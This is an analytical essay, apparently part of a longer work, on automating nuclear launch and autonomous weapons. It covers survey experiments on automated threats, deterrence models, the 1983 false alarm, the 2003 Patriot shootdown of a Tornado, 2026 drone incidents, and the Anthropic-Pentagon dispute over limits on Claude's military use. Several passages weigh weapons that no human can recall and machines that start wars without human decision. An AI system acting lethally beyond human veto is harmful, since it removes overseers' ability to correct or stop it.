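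Safer missiles don't help a government whose enemies think it unwilling to use them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automation could help convince them, including in support of aggression. They compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other can still steer. An automatic launcher leaves a government less choice than a public threat or a high state of alert does. Those measures raise the danger, but someone still has to decide to launch, which would be close to suicidal against an enemy that can strike back.

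### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, Russia's artificial intelligence systems launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the second they also confirm that the system is on.

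In September 2023, 800 British citizens each read one version. About 1,060 others did the same in February 2024, after Schwartz and Horowitz had removed a sentence in the automated version which stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, along with its counterpart in the other version. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both versions, in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one:

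| | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About 39% for both |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower |
| Fear of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

The first group's results support the theory best. Its members found the automated threat more believable, and 20 per cent of those who read about it strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the ordinary version. But between 42 and 47 per cent of the readers of each version were willing to cross it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make people see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament.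 It had no clear effect on any of these, perhaps because any nuclear threat already alarmed people so much.

The increased fear of accidents complicates this result, because the question defined an accidental launch as one that happens even if NATO stays behind the line. If the two sets of answers are comparable estimates of probability, automation raised the perceived danger of crossing the line by 12.3 points and the perceived danger of staying behind it by slightly more. People who compared the two dangers would then have had no new reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might persuade a country to give in, which makes sense if giving in would end the crisis and get the system switched off.

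The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they did not, on average, think Russia more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. In the standard theory, a 39 per cent chance has the same weight however confident one is of it, so their uncertainty shouldn't matter. It would matter if the MPs also thought that a war begun by a computer would be harder to stop, since nobody can bargain with one. The other explanation is that an MP may find it easier to defend a vote to abandon an ally by pointing to an unprecedented machine.

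*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the effects as "meaningful but modest". That seems right for a survey in which no lives depended on the answers. The results show why a government might be tempted to automate nuclear launch, and the MPs' result should worry anyone who assumes that professional politicians would treat the threat as a bluff. But the results are weak evidence that automation works by making a threat credible, because the MPs, the respondents closest to power, showed no sign of that.

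### Switching it on and proving it

A person still has to design an automatic launcher, switch it on and, if it has an off switch, refrain from using it. The launcher therefore arguably only moves the decision to an earlier date. The decision is easier then because it may still prevent the attack, as in MacIntosh's case of the button.

Whether to include an off switch is a harder problem. Suppose NATO aircraft take off for Estonia, the system begins a launch, and Putin has two minutes to stop it. He would probably rather lose Estonia than start a nuclear war, so NATO can expect him to stop the launch, and the system adds little to his threat. If he can't stop it, the threat is much stronger, but he also can't stop a launch caused by a faulty sensor. Perimeter avoided part of this problem because the leaders who might have changed their minds would have been dead by the time it acted.

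The enemy also has to believe that the machine is on. Schwartz and Horowitz told their respondents that it was, so they did not test whether a government could convince an enemy of this, which is the hardest part of the problem. A real government would very probably keep its launch software secret, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders dislike giving up control, so others may doubt that they have handed it to a machine. And if the claim frightens people, a government can make it without building anything, much as Bill could show Rose a fair program and run a different one.

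Schwartz and Horowitz reply that an attacker needn't be certain the claim is true to be deterred by it. In the game of attack and retaliation, a chance of retaliation above one half was enough to deter the attacker. Suppose the attacker thinks that human leaders would retaliate with probability 0.3 and that a machine would certainly do so. If the attacker believes with probability m that the machine is on, the chance of retaliation is 0.3 + 0.7m, which exceeds one half when m is above about 29 per cent. A government could try to raise m to that level by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly or letting foreign spies find evidence of it. The claim might also be more believable from a dictator who distrusts his generals, or from a government that is losing a war.

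This is a fair reply, but it also helps governments that bluff. If a rival needs only a 29 per cent suspicion, a government that has built nothing may be able to create it, and rivals who know this will discount claims of automation. Governments caught bluffing will also find it harder to convince anyone next time. Automation therefore gives the most leverage to a state that can prove it has automated, but proving it will probably require showing an enemy what the state most wants to hide.

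### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles. If Petrov had passed on the warning, the Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation at once.

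People often cite this incident as an argument against automatic launch. It is a strong argument against the system in the Estonia scenario, which would fire based on early-warning sensor data, but a weaker one against Perimeter. Petrov's alarm would not have triggered Perimeter even if the system had been on, because nothing had exploded. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter made such alarms less dangerous by allowing the leaders to wait.

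Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to improve early warning by processing more data, but it could also make errors harder to catch. Schwartz and Horowitz list reasons for doubt. A system that learns from examples has almost no real data on nuclear war, its operators may be unable to tell why it reached a conclusion, and hackers might trigger it. Keeping a person in the chain only partly solves these problems, because people tend to trust computers too much, and the next officer in Petrov's position might believe a false alarm.

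An invented example shows how small a risk of error can cancel the benefit. Suppose a country faces a 1 per cent chance of nuclear attack each year. An automatic launcher would halve that, but would add a 0.6 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake:

| | Without the launcher | With the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack in a year | 1% | 0.5% |
| Mistaken launch in a year | 0% | 0.6% |
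| One or the other in a year | 1% | 1.1% |
| One or the other within fifty years | 39.5% | 42.4% |

The launcher deters half of all attacks but still makes nuclear war slightly more likely. It would reduce the number of wars only if its error rate were below 0.5 per cent a year. Even then, the wars would be worse, because the launcher retaliates after every attack. On the scale used earlier for nuclear deterrence, peace is worth 1, an unanswered attack 0.4 and an attack with retaliation 0. If nobody would retaliate without the launcher, the country's expected loss each year is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. With the launcher it is about 0.011, assuming that the other side retaliates in full after a mistaken launch. The two losses would be equal if the launcher's error rate were 0.1 per cent, a sixth of the assumed rate.

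When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set off the Dead Hand, Korobushin answered that the system was off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis. In the example, this restriction would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch to 0.05 per cent if the launcher were on for one month a year and errors were no more common in that month than in any other. If the launcher still deterred half of all attacks, the expected loss would be 0.0055, slightly less than with no launcher. The assumptions about deterrence and errors are both doubtful. A launcher that is usually off does little to deter a surprise attack in quiet times, and sensors detect the most unusual activity that could be mistaken for an attack during a crisis.

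### Two automatic systems facing each other

In the Estonia scenario only Russia has an automatic launcher, and the steering-wheel tactic depends on this. If both drivers throw out their wheels, they crash. NATO might set up its own automatic system to respond to any Russian launch, and a single faulty reading in Russia could then start a nuclear exchange that nobody had decided on. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. A nuclear strike would be irreversible, unlike that fall in prices.

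If both countries in the invented example install the launcher, each adds a 0.6 per cent risk of error a year, or about 1.2 per cent together. That is more than the original 1 per cent risk, so the world would be more dangerous even if the two launchers ended all deliberate attacks.

Two systems like Perimeter, each waiting for actual explosions, might calm a crisis if both were very reliable. Neither government would gain much by killing the other's leaders, and neither would need to fire on a doubtful warning. But each country would have to rely on its enemy's sensors and software as well as its own, and it could inspect only its own.

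Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build such systems. They suggest threatening sanctions against any state that does, and rehearsing how to respond to an automated threat. They also favour a treaty against automated launch, though they admit compliance might be impossible to verify.

### Fixing the signal and leaving the decision open

An automatic launcher fixes in advance how a state will respond to an attack. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a state instead commit in advance to how it will show whether it is willing to fight, and remain free to fight or back down.

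In the model, a government holds a territory that a rival may try to seize. In a crisis, the government learns whether the territory is worth a war to it, but the rival can't tell. A resolute government can try to prove its resolve by spending money on mobilisation or military exercises. An irresolute government can bluff by doing the same, so the resolute one has to spend enough to make bluffing unprofitable.

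In one of Sawada and colleagues' numerical examples, a rival that is certain of a fight holds off two thirds of the time. An irresolute government values the territory at 0.8 but would give it up without a fight. It therefore gains 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.53, by passing for resolute, and a resolute government has to spend that much to distinguish itself from an irresolute one.

Now suppose the government binds itself to a rule before it knows how it will feel about the territory. The rule states what it will do if it turns out to be resolute and what it will do if it doesn't. Since it can't depart from the rule, it doesn't need to make copying expensive. The two actions only have to look different, and the cheapest visible action, which costs 0.1 here, is enough. To save more, the rule should give the costly action to whichever kind of government is less likely:

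| Chance that the government will be resolute | Average spending without a rule | Average spending with a rule | Who spends under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.03 | The resolute government |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.02 | The irresolute government |

In the second row, where the government will probably be resolute, it should do nothing if it is resolute and hold an exercise if it isn't. Oddly, the exercise then signals that the government would back down. A rival who knows this rule can interpret the exercise correctly, but one who doesn't might think the government would stand firm.

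Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or algorithms could enforce such a rule. The American alert system, DEFCON, already links levels of threat to prepared actions that others can see. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would notice any lowering of the alert and read it as a sign. He also warned that staying on alert was using up a lot of spare parts. An algorithm could issue warnings that lead to costly preparations, or fire ammunition where it would hurt nobody. An error in such a system would waste money or mislead a rival. Misleading a rival is dangerous in a crisis, but far less so than a mistaken launch.

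The proposal also leads to fewer wars than tying a government's hands so tightly that it always fights. If a government has a 30 per cent chance of being resolute and follows the signalling rule, it fights only when it is resolute and meets one of the third of rivals that nothing deters, which happens 10 per cent of the time. A government that has to fight in every case goes to war 33 per cent of the time. In the model, however, a government that can tie its hands that firmly still does better by doing so, because it keeps the territory two times in three even when it is irresolute. Sawada and colleagues therefore recommend their rule for states that can't create so large a penalty for backing down. With these numbers, an irresolute government would also stop wanting to tie its hands if a war left it with a net loss of more than 1.6, twice the value of the territory, which a nuclear war would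 surely exceed.

The rule is a commitment too, and governments will be tempted to break it. An irresolute government could give up 0.1 to send the same signal as a resolute one, and gain 0.53 by doing so. A law might prevent this if agencies obey it even against the president's wishes, but relying on that in a crisis would be risky. An algorithm would have to measure how much a government cares about a territory, which is harder than detecting an explosion, and officials could feed it false information. Sawada and colleagues leave the case of a government that can tamper with its own rule to later research.

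The model also assumes that a resolute government would rather fight than give way. If no kind of government would, spending money to signal resolve has no value. The proposal is therefore more useful to a NATO country deciding whether to send aircraft to Estonia than to Kavka's nation N, whose leader would never have a good reason to retaliate and so has no resolve to signal, however carefully she designs the rule.

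## A weapon that cannot be recalled after launch

An automatic nuclear launcher would carry out its owner's threat without further approval from anyone. Smaller weapons raise the same issue whenever the person who launched one has time for second thoughts before impact. In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh (2021) carries his work on threats over to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. He argues that it can be right to launch such a weapon and refuse to reconsider, and sometimes right to make reconsidering impossible.

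The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, one of MacIntosh's opponents, holds that a human being should make the decision close to the moment of killing. That moment is the last chance to reconsider, and she thinks anyone who gives it up abdicates moral and legal responsibility for the death. MacIntosh compares this last chance to the final phone call to a governor who might stop an execution.

He assumes that whoever launches the weapon has good aims, uses the best information available and chooses the act with the highest expected moral value. This assumption is generous, but it lets him ask whether even such a person should always keep the chance to reconsider.

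### Three reasons to leave a drone alone

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to an enemy headquarters an hour away and can recall it by radio. MacIntosh's reasons for not recalling it apply to three versions of this case.

In the first case, she thinks her judgement was better when she launched the weapon. She had time then to study the maps and reports, and she expected to be tired, confused by contradictory messages or tempted to flinch during the flight. MacIntosh calls this a planning case.

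In the second case, she sees during the flight that the strike will be horrible but will save more lives than it takes. MacIntosh's example is the traditional justification for bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though he takes no position on whether it was the real reason.

He calls the third a resolute choice case. The commander told the enemy that she would destroy the headquarters unless it released its prisoners by noon. By noon it has released nobody, and she launches the drone. Destroying the headquarters will now achieve nothing, and she will never deal with this enemy again. The threat was worth making only because the enemy might have believed that she wouldn't reconsider.

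In the first two versions, the commander believes, or has good reason to believe, that letting the drone continue will do more good than recalling it. In the third, she knows that it won't. She lets it continue because she judges an act by the strategy it belongs to, and the threat was a good strategy when she adopted it. Gauthier made this argument in 1984 but later stopped applying it to threats like hers. MacIntosh acknowledges that many philosophers reject it, and prefers his own argument, in which the commander has come to want to carry out the threat. A reader who rejects both arguments can still accept the reasons in the first two versions, which require nothing unusual of a rational agent.

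### Launching late and launching early

Removing the radio link would solve only a small part of the resolute commander's problem. At noon her threat has failed, the drone is still on the ground, and she has to decide whether to launch it. A straightforward maximizer with her aims would not. Without a link she can't recall the drone between noon and one o'clock, but an enemy who doubted her threat would have doubted that she would launch at all. She keeps her commitment by launching, and only her own disposition can make her do it.

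She could instead launch the drone at eleven, programmed to circle the headquarters and strike at noon unless the enemy had released the prisoners. The drone would then be a commitment device, like the bet made by Schelling's buyer. MacIntosh treats this as a separate case, named after the Doomsday Machine, in which the weapon's great virtue is that nobody can recall it. To people who doubt that a free agent could rationally carry out such a threat, he again suggests letting a machine do it. That is a sensible way to make a threat believable, but it leaves open whether a rational person can keep an unenforced commitment.

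Even this drone has to turn back if the enemy complies, or the enemy would have no reason to release anybody. The commander therefore needs a weapon that the enemy can stop by complying but that she can't stop at all. The enemy has to believe both points without being able to inspect the software.

MacIntosh also has a practical reason for leaving out the link: an enemy might use it to take over the drone. He points out that a rule always requiring reconsideration just before impact would ban guns, since nobody can stop a bullet at that point. He regards the difference between a weapon that hits within seconds and one that hits after days or years as "merely one of degree".

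However, the risk that a strike is no longer justified grows with the time between launch and impact. Suppose that in each hour there is a 1 per cent chance that the facts which justified the strike will stop being true. The risk is about three in a million for a bullet in flight for one second, 21 per cent for a weapon that waits a day, and over 99 per cent for one that waits a month.

### When the facts change

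MacIntosh accepts that the commander should sometimes call the drone back. If she discovers that many more people will die than she had predicted, she has a reason to reconsider. Compassion that she expected to feel gives her no such reason, because she allowed for it before she launched. A drone without a link could check for such changes itself and abort if it found any.

In the planning case, a drone that aborts when the facts change does what its owner would have wanted, but in the resolute choice case it also gives the enemy a way to stop the attack. An enemy who knows that the drone turns back when it detects civilians can bring civilians to the headquarters or try to fool the sensors into detecting some.

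How much such a safeguard reduces credibility depends on the stakes. In the earlier game of attack and retaliation, a retaliatory weapon with the safeguard would deter the attacker only if the attacker had less than an even chance of triggering it. But if retaliation would destroy the attacker's cities, a 5 per cent chance of it was enough, so the weapon would still deter an attacker who was 90 per cent sure of making it abort. Safeguards therefore weaken deterrence least for the most destructive weapons, which most need them.

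A machine has an advantage over the commander here because its owner can settle the grounds for aborting in advance and leave out pity and fear, so the enemy gains nothing by pleading. MacIntosh's remarks on landmines suggest that the passage of time could be another ground. He thinks the problem with landmines is that armies lay them with no plan for disarming them when the war ends, and he would accept a mine that became harmless over time. An enemy can't fake an expiry date, although one who knows the date can wait for it.

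When noon passes, the commander learns that her threat has failed, which removes her original reason for making it. MacIntosh's rule requires her to ignore this change too, because she foresaw that it might happen. Yet he had earlier argued against Gauthier that an agent in this position should reconsider, even though she had allowed for the risk of failure. He can avoid the inconsistency only through his claim that her aims have changed, or by having a device carry out the threat.

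### A British aircraft over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot is an air defence system with semi-automatic and automatic modes. CNAS (2017), an American research organisation, describes it as one of the Pentagon's first systems that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight. The battery's computer displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen.

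The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains what went wrong. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the airmen didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air traffic. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed.

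People made the final decision here, as O'Connell requires, but that didn't save the airmen. She could fairly say that accepting a computer's label within a minute hardly counts as reconsidering. But then she needs to require that the person at the controls also have time, independent information and training in how the computer can be wrong.

The incident counts more strongly against MacIntosh's planning case, because the judgement made in advance was the worse one. Whoever chose the criteria knew less about that aircraft than the crew could have learned by waiting. One of MacIntosh's examples of a precise weapon is a system that defends an aircraft carrier by shooting down whatever appears on its radar, giving priority to anything large, fast and close that doesn't identify itself as civilian. He reasons that anything above a carrier must be an enemy, but it could be a friendly aircraft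 with a broken transponder. He could answer that he defends only weapons whose owners have good reason to think reconsidering would be a mistake, but the people who taught Patriot crews to fire early presumably thought they had good reason too.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and better suited to heavy missile attacks than to the 2003 Iraq war. In thirty days, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, almost certainly stopping all of them, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriots also fired on two friendly aircraft, or one for roughly every 20,000 flights, killing three people in all. But enemy missiles were so rare that these mistakes made up two of the eleven engagements, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports as 18 per cent. If the Patriots had engaged 900 missiles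 and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2 per cent. Whether a rule for firing without a second look is sensible or reckless can therefore depend on how many missiles the enemy fires. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

### Moral control instead of human control

Critics of autonomous weapons often ask for "meaningful human control". MacIntosh instead proposes "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing should happen, whoever or whatever brings it about. He thinks we would choose a good robot that would kill only someone who deserved it over a bad person who would kill someone innocent.

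We would, but only because the robot in the example gets it right by assumption. Real commanders choose between people who make mistakes and machines whose mistakes they can't fully predict, and a human check may catch some mistakes of either kind. Moral control is a good standard for judging a strike afterwards, but it would be a poor rule for armies to promise each other to follow, because every army would declare its own weapons moral. Outsiders can at least sometimes find out whether a person approved a strike.

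Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), prefers "meaningful human certification", in which people approve a weapon rather than supervise each attack. He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper. Decades of psychological research show how badly bias, exhaustion and anger distort decisions in combat, and Heller expects that machines will eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers ever have. The Patriot crew's trust in their computer fits his account of human weakness, but the computer's error is a reason to doubt how soon machines will do better.

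### Mercy and dignity

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, as MacIntosh presents her, sees every action as a chance to learn something about morality. A man may set out to kill because he thinks justice requires it, find that he can't bring himself to do it, and conclude that justice required mercy. He has learned that a death is worse than he had thought, without discovering any new facts about the target. An autonomous weapon would take away this chance to learn.

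MacIntosh replies that many people who order killings already know how terrible killing is. He argues that the mere possibility of learning more can't be a reason to wait, because that possibility always exists and so nobody would ever act. People can also learn afterwards, by interviewing witnesses and the relatives of the dead. He also fears that killing may traumatise or coarsen people, in which case it would be better to leave the killing to a machine that suffers no such harm. These are reasonable points about the person who kills, but an inquiry afterwards comes too late for someone whom mercy would have spared. The resolute commander has a further reason to rule out mercy, because an enemy who expects mercy has less reason to release the prisoners.

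Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, held that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. He wanted a human to decide afresh each time. Peter Asaro, another critic whom MacIntosh answers, suspects that the dignity of the people killed requires a human killer. He also argues that the law should respect the public's expectation of human control. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka 2026) extends the argument to any decision about a person's life or liberty. Susienka argues that respect for that person requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if experts agree that the machine decided correctly.

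MacIntosh imagines a village that Islamic State is about to overrun, with an automatic gun as its only defence. Surely the villagers should switch it on, but as he recognises, this may show only that other considerations can outweigh dignity. He also imagines a captive who would prefer a quick death by machine to a slow beheading, partly because pleading with someone who could show pity but won't is an extra torment. That is a good reason to doubt that a human killer always makes a death more dignified. He argues less convincingly that someone dying of thirst would gladly take water from a drone, and asks why being harmed by one should be different. One answer is that killing someone, unlike giving him water, needs a justification.

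Heller objects that Heyns treats the machine as making decisions when it only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so whenever it kills, a human has already decided to kill. This is a good reply to people who imagine robots making up their own minds, but Heyns asked for a fresh decision in each case, and a rule written months earlier isn't one. Like MacIntosh, Heller places the human decision at an earlier time, so its quality is limited by how well the person making it foresaw the situation.

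### Who answers for the dead

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could justly take the blame for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, set out his reasoning in steps:

1. It is wrong to wage war unless we can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths we cause.
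2. We can't justly hold the weapon's programmer or its commanding officer responsible for the deaths it causes.
3. We can't justly hold the machine responsible either, and there is no other plausible candidate.
4. It is therefore wrong to wage war with such weapons, because doing so treats the enemy like vermin.

People now call this problem the responsibility gap. Two of the three philosophers had earlier replied that if a weapon never made mistakes, it would hardly matter that nobody could be held responsible for them. Heller thinks the gap is much exaggerated and sees no significant difference between human soldiers and autonomous weapons when it comes to criminal responsibility.

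The Tornado case gives Heller some support. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria and the planning of flight paths. Responsibility was hard to assign even though people had fired the missile. But investigators had the crew's statements, whereas Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a weapon that works without a data link may leave no operator logs or video.

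MacIntosh sometimes wants to blur responsibility. He imagines several operators who each send a drone at the same target, like a firing squad whose members don't know who fired the fatal shot. If the operators could watch and recall their drones, each might do so on finding that his was the one that would kill, and the target would survive. Removing the means of recall solves this problem. It also comes close to what worries Sparrow, because its purpose is to spare each operator from knowing that he killed anyone. MacIntosh could reply that all of them are still answerable for launching.

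### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues agree with Sparrow that such weapons disrespect the enemy, but they reject his explanation. On their account, soldiers who obey the laws of war don't wrong each other by killing, because each side has in effect given up its right not to be attacked by the other. This is a model of what soldiers accept when they enlist, not a literal contract. A person can give up such a right only to someone capable of bearing duties, which requires understanding the value of a human life. They argue that a machine can't understand this because it has no life of its own to value.

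An officer therefore can't pass his permission to kill to a machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to see a client's papers may not send them to another firm. Long-range missiles are different because the officer still chooses the target, but trained dogs would be as objectionable as robots.

A critic might say that an autonomous weapon is either a mere tool, in which case the officer does the killing, or good enough to obey the laws of war, in which case it must be a moral agent. Skerker and colleagues accept that the officer does the killing if the weapon is a mere tool. They reply convincingly to the second claim that a machine might break the rules less often than soldiers do just because it identifies objects better and reacts faster, without understanding why lives matter. But their concession is important, because if Heller is right that autonomous weapons only execute their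 owners' rules, the officer has chosen the targets and the objection to these weapons doesn't apply.

Skerker and colleagues justify the rules of war partly by their benefits to soldiers on both sides. By that reasoning, a soldier choosing the rules in advance might prefer to face machines if they recognised a surrender more reliably than frightened recruits do. Skerker and colleagues would answer that nobody can give up this right to something that can't bear duties, whatever the benefits. They don't claim that their objection always outweighs the lives such weapons might save, and one of them admits that death by robot doesn't seem worse to them than death by terrorist.

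### Machines that start a war

In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) considers machines that a state has deployed in peacetime and that attack when they detect a threat, before any official can respond. He assumes the best case, in which the threat is real, diplomacy could not have removed it, and the machines kill only where necessary. He still asks, "Who went to war here?" In the just war tradition, only a legitimate authority, usually a state, may decide to go to war, and this government may not have known there was a decision to make.

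Phillips argues that people should be able to veto a war fought in their name, and that they couldn't do so if the state had authorised the machines in advance. He also takes seriously MacIntosh's opposing argument that machines could enforce the law without bias, and finds it hard to imagine a competent machine starting the Iraq War. He leaves open whether the principle of authority should change.

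His objection is a problem for anyone who wants a deterrent that cannot be recalled, since the threat is believable only if nobody can veto it. A parliament could debate and approve the weapon and its triggers beforehand, which would give citizens a say in making the threat but not in carrying it out.

An unplanned war started by machines may be more likely. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe how encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, or automatic responses to cyberattacks, could escalate by accident. They also warn that current AI imitates judgement well enough to tempt leaders into leaving important decisions to it.

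### What weapons can do in 2026

Some defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx system, have long been able to select and engage targets by themselves. In Ukraine, a person often chooses the target and the drone finishes the attack. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian air bases, could keep tracking a target and strike it even if jamming cut their link, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*.

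On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the findings of Ukrainian officials and of specialists who examined the wreckage. Operators had sent the drone towards a particular place. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey explain in Asia Times that its software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks.

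Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. Small Wars Journal reports a drone developer's claim that Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, and that the drones cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. The government hasn't confirmed this and officially says it has no such weapons in service.

Whether a weapon is autonomous and whether anyone can recall it are separate matters:

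| Weapon | Who or what chose the target | Whether anyone could stop it after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet | The person who fired | No |
| Operation Spiderweb drones | Operators | Not if they had lost the link |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Operators chose the place, software the exact target | Unclear |
| Drones in the reported Ukrainian test | Software | No |

On 25 August, a day after the news from Zaporizhzhia broke, Euronews (2026) wrote that there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons. The two reports may disagree mainly about what counts as fully autonomous. If the specialists are right, the Molniya selected its target after launch and so counts as autonomous on the usual definition. A definition that also requires the weapon to choose where to look would exclude it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says that nobody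 can agree on what the term means.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), from the Finnish research institute FIIA, finds that governments and manufacturers are unwilling to say whether the weapons in several reported cases were fully autonomous. It also finds that human oversight of some weapons in use is clearly decreasing. Outsiders can identify a drone's computer from the wreckage, but they may not be able to tell whether its operators could have called the drone back.

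## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

A company that supplies an army with AI software may never learn how the army uses it, and the army can't be sure how the next version of the software will behave. In 2026 these two worries ended a partnership between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and led to two court cases.

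### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

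In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. In January the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the "all lawful uses" term in every AI contract.

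Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave the company's reasons. He wrote that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, although weapons that do so "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected to surveillance partly because of what the law allows. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a promise of lawful use wouldn't stop it from using AI to combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

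According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But the Pentagon refused to accept a private company setting limits on lawful operations. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

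Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk and exclude it from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The threats are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon's aim was to avoid depending on anything a supplier could withhold.

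On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws. A 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. A 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other things. Anthropic had to challenge the use of the 2010 law in California and that of the 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

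Judge Lin suspended the California measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, though the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, and they based their case on a loss of trust. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. She also doubted that the government really feared sabotage, because it was discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

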